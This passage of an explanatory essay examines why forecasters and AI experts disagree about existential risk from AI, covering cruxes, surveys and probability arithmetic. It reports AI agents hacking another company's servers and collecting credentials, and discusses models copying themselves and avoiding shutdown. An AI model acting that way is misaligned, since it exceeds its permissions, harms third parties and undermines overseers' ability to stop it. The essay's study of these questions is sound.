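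The groups also disagreed about whether AI would kill most people, not only about whether it would kill everyone. When the institute asked how likely AI was to kill more than 60% of people within a five-year period before 2100, the median answers were 32% and 1%.

### The questions that might bring them together

Participants also looked for cruxes, questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would change their forecasts for 2100. A good crux needs an uncertain answer as well as a large effect on the forecast. Someone who would sharply raise their forecast if AI killed a million people by 2030, but is sure that it won't, doesn't expect to learn much from that question.

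The best crux for bringing the groups together was whether METR or a similar organisation would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI models could work out how to copy themselves without help, acquire resources, and avoid being switched off outside a test. The median concerned participant gave this a 25% chance and the median sceptic 1%.

Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate the effect of METR's findings with one pair of participants, under the aliases Yael and Blake. Yael, who was concerned, put the probability of existential catastrophe at 22.9%, and Blake, a sceptic, put it at 0.2%. If METR found the three abilities, Yael's estimate would rise to 30.5% and Blake's would hardly change, so the gap between them would grow to about 30 percentage points. If METR didn't find them, Yael's estimate would fall to 19.4% and the gap would shrink to about 19 points. Yael and Blake thought the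 second outcome more likely, so on average they could expect to end up about one point closer, roughly 5% of the original gap.

The other strong candidate was that the computing power needed to match the best AI on a major benchmark would fall a hundredfold within a month. Both groups thought this would be a sign that AI had learned to improve itself. But several popular topics made no difference to the median member of either group, including whether US economic growth would average 4% a year to 2030 and whether the government would require companies to test AI before releasing it.

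Some answers would push the groups further apart. One question was whether at least three of five named alignment researchers would halve their own estimates of the risk by 2030. The median concerned participant's estimate would fall to 6% if they did and rise if they didn't. The median sceptic's estimate wouldn't change in either case.

However, participants may not react to events as they predicted. The concerned group had ten minutes to estimate the chance of catastrophe if AI caused two deadly incidents of increasing size by 2030, and gave 37%. They gave 17% when they had an hour to answer a slightly different version of the question. Several had also expected new policies to make little difference to their views, but became less worried that spring because of the policy response.

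### What the events of 2026 add

The Hugging Face attack is relevant to the METR question. OpenAI's agents took control of another company's servers and collected login credentials, which is good evidence that they can acquire resources. There is less evidence that they can copy themselves. The AI Security Institute's simplified tests showed fast progress on the skills involved, but in 2025 the institute doubted that models could use them in real conditions. The attack is evidence against the agents being able to avoid shutdown, since OpenAI could still stop the runs once it noticed them. The question is still open, but the sceptics' estimate of 1% now looks too low.

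Another question was whether a developer would try to disable or destroy an AI that had cost at least $10 million after it showed "power-seeking behavior", which included hacking on its own initiative. The median sceptic put the probability at 5% and the median concerned participant at 30%. The July agents clearly met the hacking condition, but whether stopping a set of test runs counts as disabling the system is debatable. Even a clear yes would have moved the median sceptic's estimate of the risk to only 0.2%.

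The 2026 evidence on other questions is less alarming. A doubling of Anthropic's pace of progress is far short of a hundredfold gain in efficiency within a month. None of the year's incidents is known to have killed anyone, so the question about two increasingly deadly events remains unanswered. The pauses at AI companies don't count towards the question about a six-month pause, which required enforced international agreements. Such a pause would have lowered the concerned group's median to 9%.

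We don't know whether the attack changed the sceptics' minds. The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel estimated a 0.3% chance of a catastrophe by 2030, but that was a month before the attack.

### What would worry a forecaster

For *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters to find out what news would change people's minds. They turned the answers into 75 forecasting questions about possible events. Eight superforecasters then estimated how likely each event was and how it would affect their forecast of AI reducing humanity to fewer than 5,000 people by 2100.

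The most informative question the experts rated was whether AI would cause deaths on a large scale by 2050 and draw an ineffective response. On average, knowing the answer would be 6.3% as informative to them as knowing the final outcome. The second most informative question, at 3.6%, was whether AI systems would seriously restrict the lives of many people in some country by 2030, for example by freezing the assets of 1% of its population for more than a year. A popular question about whether machines would match human intelligence scored only 0.14%.

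On average, the project's questions for 2030 were nine times as informative to these forecasters as popular questions on forecasting sites. Those sites mostly ask how fast AI is advancing, and faster progress alone does little to worry forecasters who doubt that capable AI would be dangerous. In the adversarial collaboration, too, the sceptics wanted to see harm, or at least dangerous behaviour, before they worried much more. The experts also cared about concrete harms, but gave more weight than the superforecasters did to whether anyone had managed to align AI.

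Eight people are too few for firm conclusions. All the experts were also worried about AI, and all the superforecasters were fairly sceptical, so McCaslin and colleagues can't tell whether the two groups wanted different evidence because of their training or what they already believed.

### Agreement over a thousand years

The participants in the 2023 collaboration disagreed much less about the distant future. Rosenberg and colleagues asked them about a wider set of bad outcomes caused by AI, including extinction, the loss of half the world's population and a severe fall in human well-being.

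| When the bad outcome happens | Concerned median | Sceptical median |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| At any time in the thousand years | 40% | 30% |

(The sceptics' figures don't add up exactly because they are medians of separate answers.)

Much of the dispute is about timing. Both groups thought it about 90% likely that AI would surpass people at more than 95% of economically important mental work by 2100. But the median forecast for when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045 among concerned participants and 2450 among sceptics. Sceptics thought that some important tasks would still need people, robots would improve more slowly than software, and society might choose not to use powerful AI widely.

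This agreement is weaker than it looks because it covers outcomes that most people would survive. For extinction that an AI brings about deliberately by 2100, the concerned group's median was 12% and the other group's was 0.02%, a six-hundredfold difference. Even the concerned group's date of 2045 is 15 years after Coxon's deadline. That group's members were recruited because they worried about AI, yet in 2023 most of them didn't expect AI to be in charge by 2030.

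### Do sceptics know the arguments?

Unlike the sceptics in that study, most AI researchers haven't spent 80 hours on the subject. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 people with a background in AI, about two-thirds of them academics, and found that their answers clustered around two views of AI. One is that AI is a tool people can control and switch off, and the other is that it is an agent that may develop a drive to preserve itself.

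Respondents who held the first picture tended to know less of the vocabulary of AI safety. Only 21% of all respondents knew the term "instrumental convergence" well or fairly well, and 63% had at most heard of it. Among people who knew "scalable oversight", the problem of supervising AI that is more capable than its supervisors, 15% agreed that we can always just turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 41% of the rest.

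Field suggests that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with the research. That is probably true of some people, but the link is weak. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking that people overstate catastrophic risks was −0.23, so one statistically accounts for only about 5% of the variation in the other. Worry could also lead to knowledge, since people who are already worried have more reason to read about AI safety.

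Field then gave respondents one of four short texts to read. Three were warnings about technology, including one by Stuart Russell, and the fourth was a news article that didn't mention extinction. Opinions barely changed, and the warnings had no clearly greater effect than the article. A few minutes' reading is a poor test on its own, but 80 hours of discussion hardly changed the sceptics' views in the 2023 study either.

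The sample is also limited, because only about 10% of those invited replied and roughly ten of the respondents were safety researchers, most of them from a single fellowship programme. Of the respondents, 77% said that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but someone can think that and still put the probability of extinction by 2030 at one in 10,000.

### A thousandfold gap from four steps

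Two people can reach very different estimates of the risk without disagreeing greatly on any single question. The table gives made-up probabilities for the four conditions that extinction by 2030 would require. Each probability assumes that the conditions above it have been met.

| Condition | More worried person | Less worried person |
|---|---|---|
| AI far surpasses people within the next few years | 50% | 5% |
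| It acts against people | 50% | 10% |
| It has or can get the means to kill everyone | 50% | 10% |
| It finishes before the end of 2030 | 80% | 20% |
| All four | 10% | 0.01% |

The more worried person is ten times as confident about the first condition, five times as confident about each of the second and third, and four times as confident about the last. These differences multiply to a factor of 1,000.

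Suppose the less worried person reads METR's next report and comes to think superintelligence is as likely as the other person does. Their estimate of the extinction risk rises from 0.01% to 0.1%, which is still a hundredth of the other person's. This helps explain why the 2023 participants couldn't find one question that would close much of the gap.

Two experts can also agree on how strong a piece of evidence is and still disagree about the risk. If both consider an incident twice as likely in a world where AI will kill everyone by 2030 as in a world where it won't, then by Bayes' rule each should double their *odds*, the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. An expert who started at 10% would rise to about 18%, and one who started at 0.01% would rise to 0.02%. The less worried expert would need about ten independent incidents of that strength to reach 10%,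 and the same incidents would bring the other to 99%.

*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) also splits p(doom) into four probabilities. It offers rough guesses for each that approximately reproduce published estimates, from LeCun's 0% to Yudkowsky's almost 100%. This shows how such a gap could arise, but it doesn't show that LeCun or Yudkowsky reached their figures this way, because a chain of four probabilities can produce almost any total.

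### When several routes lead to the same end

Many people who worry about AI object to this kind of multiplication, because an AI that failed in one way could try another. If there were ten independent routes to extinction, each with a 1% chance, the total risk would be 1 − 0.99^10, or nearly 10%.

The objection is a good argument against multiplying the steps of a single story, such as the "race" ending of *AI 2027*. It is weaker against the four conditions, because the third covers every means of killing people, including ones nobody has thought of. The routes also aren't independent. An AI could use a virus or an army of robots, but either would require it to be very capable and to act against people. The less worried person puts the chance of those two conditions together at 0.5% (5% of 10%), so the total couldn't be higher than that even if extra routes made the last two conditions certain.

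However, the second condition can be met in several ways. An AI might have misaligned aims, pick them up from other AIs, or follow the orders of someone who wants mass death. Someone who considered only one of these when estimating 10% should raise that estimate.

One of the concerned participants, under the alias Teshi, made a more basic argument, which the sceptics' summary left out. Teshi would list what must go right for humanity to survive, rather than what must go wrong for it to die, as sceptics do. If survival required four things, each with an 80% chance, humanity would have only a 41% chance of surviving. Teshi calls the sceptics' reasoning "default-success" and the concerned group's "default-failure".

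The arithmetic works equally well in both directions, so the answer depends on which outcome we should expect by default. Teshi's list is a reasonable place to start once a superintelligence with its own aims exists. Until then, people don't need to do anything clever to survive it. The sceptics' list suits 2030 better, because the deadline is about four years away and a delay at any step is enough to keep humanity alive past it. Teshi's list becomes more appropriate for later deadlines.

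### Whose expertise counts

Nobody is an expert on all four conditions. Machine-learning researchers know most about how fast AI might improve, and alignment researchers know most about what goals it might have. Whether it could kill everyone is mostly a question for people who understand disease, weapons and industry. Forecasters know how often confident predictions fail. An estimate from any of these people combines knowledge of one or two conditions with guesses about the rest.

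The 2023 participants mostly trusted people like themselves. For the median sceptic, the most informative question was whether superforecasters would become more worried. For the median concerned participant, the most informative question that would be answered by 2030 was whether alignment researchers would become less worried. Rosenberg and colleagues think participants assumed that if people whose reasoning they trusted had changed their minds, those people had probably seen something important, so they don't consider this mere conformity.

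In the 2022 tournament, the experts beat the superforecasters on AI but not overall, so the results didn't settle whose judgement of extinction risk is better. The experts gave higher probabilities of extinction from every cause the tournament covered, including nuclear weapons and disease, although the difference was much larger for AI. Part of the gap may therefore come from a general difference between specialists and forecasters that has little to do with what either group knows about AI.

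### Who goes into AI safety

People who already fear AI are more likely to choose a career in making it safe, so a survey of safety researchers would find a lot of fear even if their work had taught them nothing new. In Field's results, safety researchers averaged 1.6 on whether people overstate catastrophic risks from AI, and academics averaged 3.3, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). This gap fits that explanation, but it would also appear if studying the problem had made people worried. Separating the two explanations would require recording researchers' views before they entered the field and again some years later, which none of these studies did.

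Another reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary suspected that people who work on AI safety find it hard to change their minds because, if they are right about the danger, they may be among the most important people in history. Giving up the belief would mean giving up that importance, whereas a superforecaster who moved from 0.1% to 2% would lose very little. This bias is plausible, but the reader offered no measurements of it. Selection has the opposite effect among people who build AI, since those who think it is likely to kill everyone have a strong reason not to build it, and some of them leave, as Coxon did.

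Personality may also play a part. The sceptics spent longer on each question and were more likely to meet deadlines, which Rosenberg and colleagues take as a hint that they were more conscientious. Each group had only 11 people, so this evidence is only suggestive.

### The record of past predictions of doom

Sceptics often point out that many past predictions of disaster were wrong. One participant in the 2023 study cited Y2K, the fear that computers would fail when the year changed from 1999 to 2000. Paul Ehrlich's *The Population Bomb* (1968) predicted that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s, but famines killed far fewer.

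The record of failed predictions of disaster is a good reason to distrust confident warnings based on a persuasive story. But for extinction, the record would look the same however dangerous the world had been, because nobody would survive to see that a prediction of extinction was correct. Warnings can also lead people to prevent the disaster. Programmers spent years fixing the Y2K problem, and people still disagree about how bad it would have been if they hadn't.

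Predictions that AI would fail have a poor record too. The superforecasters in the 2022 tournament, for example, expected AI to reach Olympiad gold ten years later than it did. Someone should therefore raise their estimate for the first condition in the chain because forecasters have underestimated AI, and lower their estimates for the later conditions because of past false alarms about disaster.

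### Marketing and money

Each side accuses the other of having a financial motive. AI powerful enough to end the world would presumably be worth a great deal of money, so warning about it can also be a way to advertise it. And a company that wants customers, investors and light regulation has reason to say that everything is under control.

The charge that extinction warnings are marketing has some basis, since AI companies benefit from seeming to have built something extraordinary, but it explains few of the estimates. Coxon gave up shares by leaving when he did, and Hinton and Bengio don't depend on chatbot sales. If the warnings were a sales pitch, executives should also sound more frightened in public than in private, but Coxon described them as more frightened in private.

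There is even less evidence for the opposite charge, that sceptics are protecting the AI industry. Marcus, Narayanan and Kapoor are critics of the industry, and most of the sceptics in the 2023 study were superforecasters with no obvious stake in it. In Field's survey, industry respondents agreed slightly more than academics that others overstate catastrophic risks (averaging 3.6 compared with 3.3), but there were only about 18 of them, so the difference could easily be due to chance. Industry respondents also disagreed more strongly than academics that safety work often slows progress and wastes time, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that they were protecting their employers.
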